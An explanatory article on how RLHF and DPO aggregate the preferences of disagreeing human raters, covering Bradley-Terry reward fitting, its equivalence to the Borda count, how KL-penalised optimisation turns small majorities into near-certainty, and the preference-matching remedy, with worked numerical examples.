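# Whose preferences a policy serves when trained on disagreeing annotators

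## How a policy is trained on the judgements of people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers requests in ways people like. Developers show raters, who are mostly paid contractors, several answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a scoring function to the raters' choices and train the model to write answers that score highly. By 2024, RLHF had become the main way OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google adapted their models to human wishes, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024).

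Raters often disagree about which answer is better, but the scoring function gives each answer a single number, and the model learns only from that number. Some raters' preferences therefore shape the model more than others', and usually no one has decided whose should.

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. Training on preferences changes these probabilities.

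### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that most later work follows. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by people, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced the reference policy, the model before any preference training. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Finally, the researchers trained the policy on another 31,000 prompts against scores fitted to these rankings, without people judging the individual answers.

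In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two answers at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful answer, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one. The interface also recorded how strongly workers preferred the answer they chose. The team dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

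Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

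The reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model, remove its last layer and put in its place an output of one number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising

L(r) = − average over D of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where D is the set of comparisons, y_w the answer that the rater chose and y_l the one the rater passed over. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out, comparisons can only ever reveal differences in score. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would leave the fit unchanged.

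The formula does not identify the rater. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters always choose the first answer and 30 always choose the second. Or suppose that all 100 waver, each choosing the first answer 70% of the time. The fitted scores for this pair of answers are the same in both cases, even though only the first group contains a dissenting minority. The Bradley-Terry model treats the disagreement in both cases as noise around one shared opinion. Conitzer and colleagues call pooling diverse raters this way a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

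The formula also averages over comparisons rather than people, so a rater who does ten times as many comparisons has ten times the influence. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 of their crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data.

### From scores to a policy

The next step trains the policy to earn high scores without straying far from the reference policy, written π_ref. The objective is to find the π that maximises

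average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where the average runs over prompts x and over answers y that the policy itself produces. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours answers that the old one seldom gave. The number β sets the price of moving away, and a small β means hard optimisation.

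Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The penalty keeps the policy to the kinds of answer that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from settling on one high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution, provided that the policy can take any shape:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

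The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The resulting policy maximizes the objective because, for a single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and this policy. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are the same.

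Z(x) drops out when one compares two answers to the same prompt:

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

An answer's final share thus depends on how likely the reference policy was to produce it, how much more reward it gets than other answers, and β. Raters influence only the difference in reward. A view that the reference policy almost never produced starts with a very small share, whatever raters think of it.

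Training only approximates this optimum. Bai and colleagues set the penalty coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than a tenth of a point from the reward. The length of training probably had more effect than the penalty on how far the policy moved.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), and the Z term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only differences in reward. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the best fit is the same policy that reward fitting followed by KL-penalised training would reach. As in reward fitting,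 the DPO loss pools everyone's choices without accounting for who made them.

### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. A second group, who contributed no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The researchers thought these rates were quite high for such a complex task, and for comparison cited 73% agreement among researchers judging summaries in earlier work.

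Bai and colleagues reported a lower figure, about 63%, and called it poor. It measures how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, not how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The team also suspected the sample was unlucky, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

OpenAI chose contractors for InstructGPT partly for their agreement with its researchers, whereas Anthropic picked workers mainly on how well they wrote. This selection does not seem to explain the consensus among OpenAI's contractors, because a second group that skipped the screening test agreed with one another more often than the first group did.

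These figures are from 2022, and later ones fall in the same range. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, four university-educated native English speakers judged each pair of answers. Agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task, with an average of 67.0%.

Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. They agreed only 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference. Some of the disagreement seems to be about how to weigh helpfulness against safety, which each rater has to decide privately when giving a single overall verdict.

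An average agreement rate gives little information about minority views. A rate of 72.6% would result if every comparison split the raters 84 to 16, or if 45% of comparisons were unanimous and the other 55% split the raters evenly. The first case has a sizeable minority on every comparison, while the second has full agreement on nearly half of them and no majority on the rest. InstructGPT's training data could hardly settle which case was closer to the truth, because most comparisons were each labelled by a single contractor out of about 40. The rate also doesn't distinguish careless labelling from sincere disagreement.

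Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward model had learned only the preferences of particular people. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the groups used in training. This small drop is good evidence that the contractors had similar preferences, but much weaker evidence about anyone else's. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI found them through the same two vendors, and they all worked from instructions its researchers wrote.

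### Four things that serving people could mean

Whether a policy serves people who disagree depends on what "serving" means, and the word has at least four possible meanings here. The policy could maximize average utility, the mean of how much each person values the answer. It could give the answer the majority prefers on each question. It could answer in proportion to the views people hold, so that a view with 30% support appears in 30% of answers. Or it could protect the worst-off group by choosing the answer under which that group fares best, whichever group that is for each answer.

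Ten people each ask a model for an opinion on a poem they have written. Six enjoy frank criticism and four are easily discouraged. The model can give a frank answer, a tactful one that keeps most of the criticism, or an encouraging one that leaves most of it out. The table shows how much each person values each answer, from 0 to 10. The last row describes a policy that gives each group's favourite answer in proportion to the group's size.

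| Policy | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always frank | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Always tactful | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Always encouraging | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Frank 60%, encouraging 40% | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

The majority chooses the frank answer, which six of the ten prefer to either alternative. The tactful answer has the highest average, and the encouraging answer is best for the worst-off group. Proportional answering gives the mixture in the last row, which is worse than the tactful answer for both groups.

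If each of the ten always picks the answer they value more, the frank answer beats the tactful one in 60% of comparisons. The six who prefer the frank answer each gain one point from it and the other four each lose three, but the data doesn't include those amounts. A developer who wanted the highest average would need to know how much people care and have some way to compare one person's points with another's.

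Majority rule also has difficulty when the majority's preferences run in a circle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Three established voting rules each pick a different winner. C wins under the Borda count, which scores an option by the share of comparisons it wins. A wins under instant runoff, and B wins under a rule that discards the narrowest majority.

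Conitzer and colleagues defend proportional answering on the grounds that any single answer to a controversial question will leave out considerations that matter to one side, so fairness may count against always giving the same one. They also suggest a single reply that lists several representative answers. Rafailov and colleagues give a counterexample to proportional answering: if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it half the time. Proportional answering seems reasonable for matters of taste or value but bad for matters of fact, and a policy has to handle both.

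The case for protecting the worst-off is strongest when an answer affects some people far more than others. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average rater's preference is always the right target, and suggested giving extra weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. As a general rule, though, the principle takes no account of how many people are in each group. In the example above, the encouraging answer would still be chosen if the discouraged poets were four in a thousand.

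The standard training objective does not specify any of these four aims. It rewards the policy for high scores, and which aim this serves depends on how fitting turns the raters' choices into scores.

### What human comparisons still do in 2026

Developers now have other sources of reward. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, the model judges which of two candidate answers better fits a set of written principles. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, the model's probability of choosing each answer then becomes training data for a reward model, so the later steps can stay the same. Automatically checked rewards, which Liu and colleagues list among the recent extensions of RLHF, don't use preferences at all. Instead, a program tests, for example, whether code runs correctly.

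Anthropic still uses people's comparisons alongside these. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers. It also states that training after the initial text-prediction stage aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure for the European market, lists preference data for reinforcement learning, feedback that users give through thumbs buttons, and synthetic data from the company's own unreleased models.

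OpenAI's documents are less definite. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists conversations from products such as ChatGPT, text generated by earlier models, and examples of professional work made by vendors and experienced practitioners, but doesn't mention preference comparisons. The system card for GPT-5.6 does list data from users and "human trainers". The card for GPT-6 Astra attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by people, models or programs.

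Neither company's training summary gives the share of training that rests on human comparisons. Automatic checks have presumably replaced many of these comparisons in mathematics and programming, where a program can mark an answer right or wrong. No program can do that for the opinion on the poem, so the reward there still has to come from somebody's preferences, or from a model applying principles that somebody wrote. Written principles do not remove the disagreement either, because someone must still decide who has a say in the constitution, as Conitzer and colleagues observe. Anthropic's researchers said their first constitution was put together in a "fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

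## What one reward fitted to many raters ranks highest

A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons of many raters ranks answers by how often they win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this ranking is the one the Borda count would give. The Borda count is a voting rule that goes back to the eighteenth century. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against the other sampled answers, averaged over raters:

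B(y) = average over sampled answers z of P(y preferred to z)

Here P(y preferred to z) is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to z. The theorem is that the fitted score r(y) is higher than r(y′) exactly when B(y) is higher than B(y′). Developers get this rule by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, even if they didn't choose it.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It does not assume that raters agree or that the Bradley-Terry model describes them correctly, so it applies to raters who want different things.

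Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The main example here is the rater's identity. Other examples are a lapse of attention and, if a developer merges data gathered under different instructions, the standard the rater was applying. Context is only hidden if the prompt doesn't reveal it. When the researchers first trained on Anthropic's comparisons, which mix judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the prompts revealed which standard applied. They had to relabel half the data under the opposite standard to hide it. A user who writes "please be gentle" also reveals part of the context that would otherwise be hidden, so a reward model can respond to it.

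### Why scores follow win rates

Suppose that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and consider a small change to the score of one answer, y. The loss changes at a rate proportional to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y preferred to z)]

The first term in the bracket is the win rate that the scores predict for y against z, and the second is the actual win rate. At the minimum this average must be zero, since otherwise a small change in r(y) would lower the loss further. Therefore

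average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = B(y)

So the fit matches each answer's predicted overall win rate to its actual one. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of win rates to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. It credits Anderson and colleagues (2009) with a theorem close to the modern one.

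Of the ten people with poems, six like the frank answer best, then the tactful one, then the encouraging one, and the other four rank them in the opposite order. If everyone always picks the answer they value more, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for frank, 0 for tactful and −0.27 for encouraging.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Frank over tactful | 60% | 56.7% |
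| Frank over encouraging | 60% | 63.3% |
| Tactful over encouraging | 60% | 56.7% |

The fitted scores predict the wrong win rate for every pair of answers. No scores could get all three pairs right, because two score gaps that each predict a 60% win rate add up to a gap that predicts 69%. But the scores predict each answer's overall win rate exactly, at 60% for frank, 50% for tactful and 40% for encouraging. The frank answer gets the highest score, although the tactful answer has the highest average utility.

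The same result applies to DPO. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that with enough data, the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy follows the order of the Borda counts. An answer with a high Borda count can still be rare if the reference policy rarely produces it.

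### How strong preferences lose their strength

Borda count and average utility both average over raters, but they average different quantities. For raters who always pick the answer they value more, Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the identity

B(y) = average over raters of F(u(y))

where u(y) is how much a rater values the answer. F converts this value into a percentile, the share of sampled answers that the same rater values less, with ties counting half. Average utility is the mean of u(y) itself.

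In the poem example, all ten people ranked the tactful answer second of three. Its percentile is therefore the same for both groups, although it is a much closer second for the six. If the four hated the frank answer ten times as much, they would still rank it last, and its Borda count would not change.

The values a person assigns to a large sample of answers may roughly follow a bell curve. F is then S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Improving an answer from average to good therefore raises it many percentiles, while improving it from excellent to life-changing raises it hardly any.

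The researchers illustrate the consequences with an assistant that helps school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, and some comparisons include information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This spares most students a small inconvenience, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

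Suppose that including the information, rather than leaving it out, has a utility of −1 for 80% of the students and +10 for the other 20%. Including it therefore raises their average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2.

Raters sometimes pick the answer they value less. A common assumption is that a rater picks an answer with probability σ(k × difference in value between it and the alternative), where k is the rater's decisiveness. With k = 1, students who mildly dislike the information choose it 26.9% of the time, and students who need it choose it 99.995% of the time. It therefore wins 0.8 × 26.9% + 0.2 × 99.995% = 41.5% of comparisons. The fitted reward is the score that reproduces this win rate, log(0.415 / 0.585) = −0.34, which is negative even though the answer's average utility is positive.

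If the information were worth +1,000 instead of +10 to the students who need it, the win rate would rise by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. These students already choose it practically every time, and their votes don't record how strongly they prefer it.

The outcome also depends on how decisive the raters are:

| Decisiveness k | Comparisons won by the Pell Grant answer | Fitted reward |
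|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.6% | +0.11 |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| Always pick the answer they value more | 20.0% | −1.39 |

The poorer students fare better when raters are hesitant than when they are decisive. When k is small, a rater who hardly cares chooses almost at random, while one who cares a lot still chooses fairly reliably, so the win rate carries some information about how much raters care. Decisive raters' choices lack this information because they report a slight preference and an urgent need in the same way.

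Compression into percentiles also has a benefit: it limits what any one person can contribute. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Percentiles also avoid the need to compare one person's points with another's. Anonymous comparisons cannot in general recover average utility, but fitting a score by least squares would recover it if raters could report their values as numbers on a common scale.

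### When the ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the fitted reward ranks answers by average utility. Each rater's utility for an answer can be written as the average utility plus a personal deviation. The condition requires these deviations to be independent from answer to answer and to have the same distribution for every answer. The distribution must also allow small differences between deviations, as normal and uniform distributions do. An answer with a higher average then wins more often against any given opponent than one with a lower average, because the deviations give no answer an advantage.

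Slips of attention and passing moods probably come close to meeting this condition. Differences in values often don't, because some answers divide people far more than others. The two groups of students differ by eleven points on the Pell Grant answer and by none on the answer without it. In the poem example, the groups differ by ten points on the frank answer and one point on the encouraging one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the two rankings can also agree when it fails.

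In one simulation, each answer was a number between 0 and 1, and raters disagreed only about answers of 0.8 or higher. All raters valued an answer below 0.8 at exactly its number. From 0.8 upwards, half valued an answer at twice its number and the other half at zero, so average utility rose smoothly all the way to 1. The Borda count climbed to 0.90 just below 0.8 and fell to 0.45 just above it, because half the raters ranked those answers last. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility.

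### How the winner depends on the alternatives

Borda count scores each answer by comparing it with the others in the sample, so adding an answer that almost nobody wants can change the winner. Suppose the model sometimes responds to a poem with a non-committal "Thanks for sharing". The six who enjoy frank criticism value this at 1, below everything else. The four who are easily discouraged value it at 2, above the frank answer and below the tactful one.

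| Answer | Wins with three answers sampled | Wins with the non-committal reply added | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 60% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Tactful | 50% | 67% | 6.6 |
| Encouraging | 40% | 60% | 5.4 |
| Non-committal | – | 13% | 1.4 |

All ten people prefer the tactful answer to the non-committal reply, but only six prefer the frank answer to it. Including the new reply therefore adds more wins for the tactful answer than for the frank one, and the tactful answer moves into first place even though nobody has changed their mind about either. If the other three answers are equally common in the sample, this happens once the non-committal reply makes up more than a seventh of the sample.

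Here the extra answer helps the one with the highest average utility. An extra answer can also hurt it, as in an example from Shirali and colleagues where two rater types are equally common and raters choose with k = 1.

| Answer | Value to type A | Value to type B | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Suppose y₁ and y₂ are equally common in the sample. y₂ has the highest Borda count when y₃ makes up 2% of the sample, but y₁ has the highest when y₃ makes up 4%. In direct comparisons, y₂ beats y₁ 50.2% to 49.8%, but y₁ wins 57.5% of its comparisons with y₃, while y₂ wins only 52.0%. Once y₃ is common enough, y₁'s better record against it outweighs y₂'s small lead over y₁. More data would not help, because the fitted reward is already correct for the sample it comes from.

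This example is unusually sensitive because of the near-tie. A second result in the same paper doesn't depend on such a small change. When all three answers are equally common, y₁ ranks first if k = 1 and y₂ ranks first if k = 0.5, although the average utilities are the same in both cases.

To find out how often sampling could matter with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They grouped respondents by party leaning, treated each group as a rater type, and estimated how much each group valued an option from how many of its members chose it. They used these values to calculate the chance that one option would beat another. For each question, they then looked for the smallest departure from equal sampling that would change the Borda ranking.

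Changing how often each option is sampled could change the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and could put a different option first for 136, or 9%. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough.

One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next car. With equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Shifting 20% of the sampling probability was enough to change the Borda winner.

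These counts show how often some choice of sample could change the result, not how often developers' actual samples do. The respondents picked one option from a list rather than comparing pairs, so the win rates depend on a model of choice. Grouping respondents by party leaning also ignores disagreement within each party. The researchers add that Borda count and average utility gave the same ranking on most questions, possibly because the groups answered so similarly. On topics that divide people more sharply, the choice of sample would presumably change the result more often, and the two rankings would presumably differ more often.

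In preference training, the answers being compared come from a language model, often the reference policy itself, so the model's output patterns affect the scores as well as the starting probabilities. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a model tends to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers. They report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that near-copies of one answer can change the scores of unrelated answers. The number of copies depends on how developers sampled and filtered the answers, not only on what people prefer.

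### Where Borda count and majority rule part

In the Pell Grant case, 80% of the students would rather not see the information, and Borda count gives the same result as majority rule if raters always pick the answer they value more. This is because there are only two answers, so each answer's Borda count is its share of the votes. With three or more answers, Borda count and majority rule can disagree.

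Majority vote and Borda count can disagree when one answer beats every other by a small margin and another has one narrow loss and some very wide wins. With the non-committal reply added to the poem example, the frank answer still beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, meaning the answer that wins every head-to-head comparison. The tactful answer loses to it by 40 to 60 but ranks first by Borda count because every rater prefers it to the non-committal reply.

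The majority and average utility can even agree on an answer that the fitted reward places second. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example:

| Answer | Value to raters | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60% of raters, 0 to the rest | 6.0 |
| b | 3 to 90% of raters, 1 to the rest | 2.8 |
| c | 2 to everyone | 2.0 |

The same 60% who love answer a prefer it to both b and c, and everyone who values b at 1 is among the 40% who get nothing from a. Answer a therefore beats both b and c by 60 to 40, while b beats c by 90 to 10. The Borda counts are 60% for a and 65% for b. (The paper gives 0.57 and 0.60 because it includes each answer's tie with itself.) A developer who wanted either majority rule or the highest average value would choose a, but the reward model scores b highest.

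The two rules can diverge only to a limited extent. A Condorcet winner wins more than half of its comparisons with every other answer, so its Borda count is always above average. An answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote can never have the highest Borda count.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that current practice avoids the conflict. Developers usually pay only one rater to judge each pair of answers, so every recorded win rate is either 0 or 100%. They proved that the fitted reward then always ranks first any answer that wins all its comparisons (a Condorcet winner). They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite violating most of the standard axioms for voting rules.

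The proof is sound, but its guarantee applies to the recorded labels, where the "majority" on each pair is a single person. If a different, randomly chosen person judges each pair of the original three answers to the poem, the frank answer wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the frank answer is the population's Condorcet winner but not the data's. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts will average out some of this sampling noise, but averaging also brings back the intermediate win rates that the guarantee rules out.

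A developer can get majority rule deliberately by asking several raters about each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues proved that the fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of pairwise majority votes they win. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems use such majority labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports Hollender and Kraiczy's result that reweighting the loss can also make the reward follow pairwise majorities.

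With majority labels, the frank answer wins all three of its votes and comes first again, even with the non-committal reply in the sample. A step that looks like routine data cleaning therefore decides whether the model learns to be frank or tactful, and it removes the evidence that four in ten people disagreed.

Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In the example with four answers, the six could pretend that the non-committal reply is their second choice. The frank answer would then return to first place, winning 60% of its comparisons, ahead of the non-committal reply with 53% and the tactful answer with 47%. Paid contractors have little to gain from misreporting and would need some idea of how others will vote, but users who rate answers in a product they rely on have more at stake.

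### When the reward model cannot score each answer separately

The Borda theorem applies to an ideal reward model, which can change one answer's score without affecting any other. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, which lets it score answers no rater has seen. Changing those parameters to fit one comparison also changes the scores of answers in other comparisons.

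This can break even the most basic property of the Borda count, which is that an answer every rater prefers to another always has the higher count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model can rank such a pair in the wrong order, even with complete data from every rater. The proof concerns linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its fixed features. The weights that best fit all the comparisons may get a unanimous one wrong if other comparisons have more influence on the loss.

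The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Developers also often train the features along with the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. Borda count is therefore best treated as an approximation of the ranking for a large neural network trained on varied data, and the simulation with numbered answers is too simple to show how close the approximation is.

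## How optimisation turns a small majority into near-certainty

Suppose that 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. The fitted rewards of the two answers differ by only log(0.51 / 0.49) ≈ 0.04, but a policy that simply maximises average reward gives the first answer every time. Its average reward is the mean of the two rewards, weighted by how often it gives each answer, so shifting any probability to the answer with the higher reward raises the average. This is true however small the gap is, unless the two rewards are exactly equal, in which case every mixture of the answers has the same average reward.

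The KL penalty is therefore the only part of the standard objective that keeps the second answer's probability above zero. That probability depends on the penalty's strength β and on how often the reference policy gave the answer.

### What happens to a 60–40 split

Suppose that the model in the poem example can only be frank or encouraging. Six in ten raters prefer the frank answer, so its fitted reward is higher by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. If p is the share of raters who prefer y₁, the optimal policy for two answers satisfies

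π(y₁) / π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The optimal policy's odds are the raters' odds, here 1.5 to 1, raised to the power 1/β and multiplied by the reference policy's odds. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent formula for both RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the frank answer.

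| Reference policy (frank–encouraging) | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 80–20 | 85.7% | 99.6% |
| 20–80 | 27.3% | 93.5% |

Only the first cell matches the raters. The other cells depart from 60% for two separate reasons.

Hard optimisation is one way a small majority becomes near-certainty. At β = 0.1, odds of 1.5 (a 60–40 split) are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 58, and an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, even a 51–49 split becomes 98–2.

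The penalty does so little because becoming certain adds only a small divergence. Going from an even mixture to always being frank adds log 2 = 0.69. At β = 0.1 that takes 0.07 points off the objective, while the average reward rises by half the reward gap of 0.405, or 0.20 points. At β = 1 the same move would take off 0.69 points, more than the reward gained. These comparisons also depend on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

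The other reason is that the result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy already favoured the frank answer by 80–20, no value of β can bring the trained policy down to 60%, because the raters' majority pushes the frank answer's share above 80%. If it favoured the encouraging answer by 80–20, a β of about 0.23 gives 60–40. But that value is right for this one prompt, and a developer normally sets one β for all prompts.

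With three answers, the share of the lowest-scoring one shrinks even faster. The scores fitted earlier to the three answers to the poem were 0.27 (frank), 0 (tactful) and −0.27 (encouraging). With these scores, an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the frank answer 93.4% of the time, the tactful one 6.2% and the encouraging one 0.4%, even though four of the ten annotators liked the encouraging answer best.

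Training seldom reaches the optimum, so these percentages show where the objective pushes the policy rather than where it ends up. But a policy can become certain about one question with only a small change. Becoming certain between two answers that were equally likely at the start takes a divergence of less than one, and divergences in Anthropic's 2022 experiments reached about 100.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same closed form. It argues that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because any answer the reference policy can produce keeps some probability under the trained policy. This is correct, but that probability can be extremely small. At β = 0.01, with a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the encouraging answer preferred by 40% of raters would appear about twice in 10¹⁸ samples.

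### Preference collapse without any error in the reward

Jiancong Xiao, Weijie Su and Qi Long of the University of Pennsylvania named the near-disappearance of minority preferences in training "preference collapse". Their argument, first released in 2024, assumes that the reward model's scores reproduce the raters' choices exactly and that training finds the true optimum. Even then, the probability the policy gives each answer depends on the reference policy as well as on the raters. It matches the share of raters who prefer that answer in general only if β = 1 and the reference policy gave the answers equal probability.

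Real reference policies give some answers more often than others. If one gives the encouraging answer 1% of the time and the frank answer 99%, then at β = 1 the trained policy gives the encouraging answer 0.7% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer it. If 60% of raters preferred it, its share would still be only 1.5%. This form of collapse disadvantages people whose preferred answer the reference policy rarely gave, whether they are a minority or a majority.

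Changing the kind of penalty doesn't solve this. KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which measure the distance between two policies by averaging a convex function f of the ratio between their probabilities. Xiao, Su and Long show that the reference policy's share still multiplies the result under other members of the family. Most of them also distort the raters' proportions when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, a case in which KL preserves them.

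*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) nevertheless recommends other f-divergences to counter the loss of diversity when a program checks the answers. The two positions are compatible. A different divergence may help a policy keep the variety of its reference policy, which is useful for finding several correct solutions, but it cannot turn the reference policy's proportions into the raters' proportions.

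### Preference matching

Xiao, Su and Long propose a remedy called preference matching. They want a policy with π(y | x) proportional to exp(r(x, y)), so that when there are two answers, the policy chooses each as often as the raters do. They then ask what term R(π) a developer would have to add to the reward to make this policy optimal.

For a single prompt, the objective is the sum of π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))] over all answers. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not help, so r(y) + R(π) + π · R′(π) must be the same for every answer. In the desired policy r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting gives

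R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of π · R(π), and integrating yields

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂ / π

The two constants don't affect which policy is best. The remaining term, −log π averaged over the policy's own answers, is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its answers are. So the objective is reward plus entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy and no reference policy.

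In practice this produced gibberish, because nearly all strings of words are meaningless and an entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over them. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower is better. On OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, perplexity was about 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with ordinary RLHF. The researchers therefore kept the entropy bonus only where the reference policy's probability exceeds a threshold, and used the KL penalty everywhere else. The threshold presumably applies to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, since they tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 and hardly any complete answer has a probability near that range.

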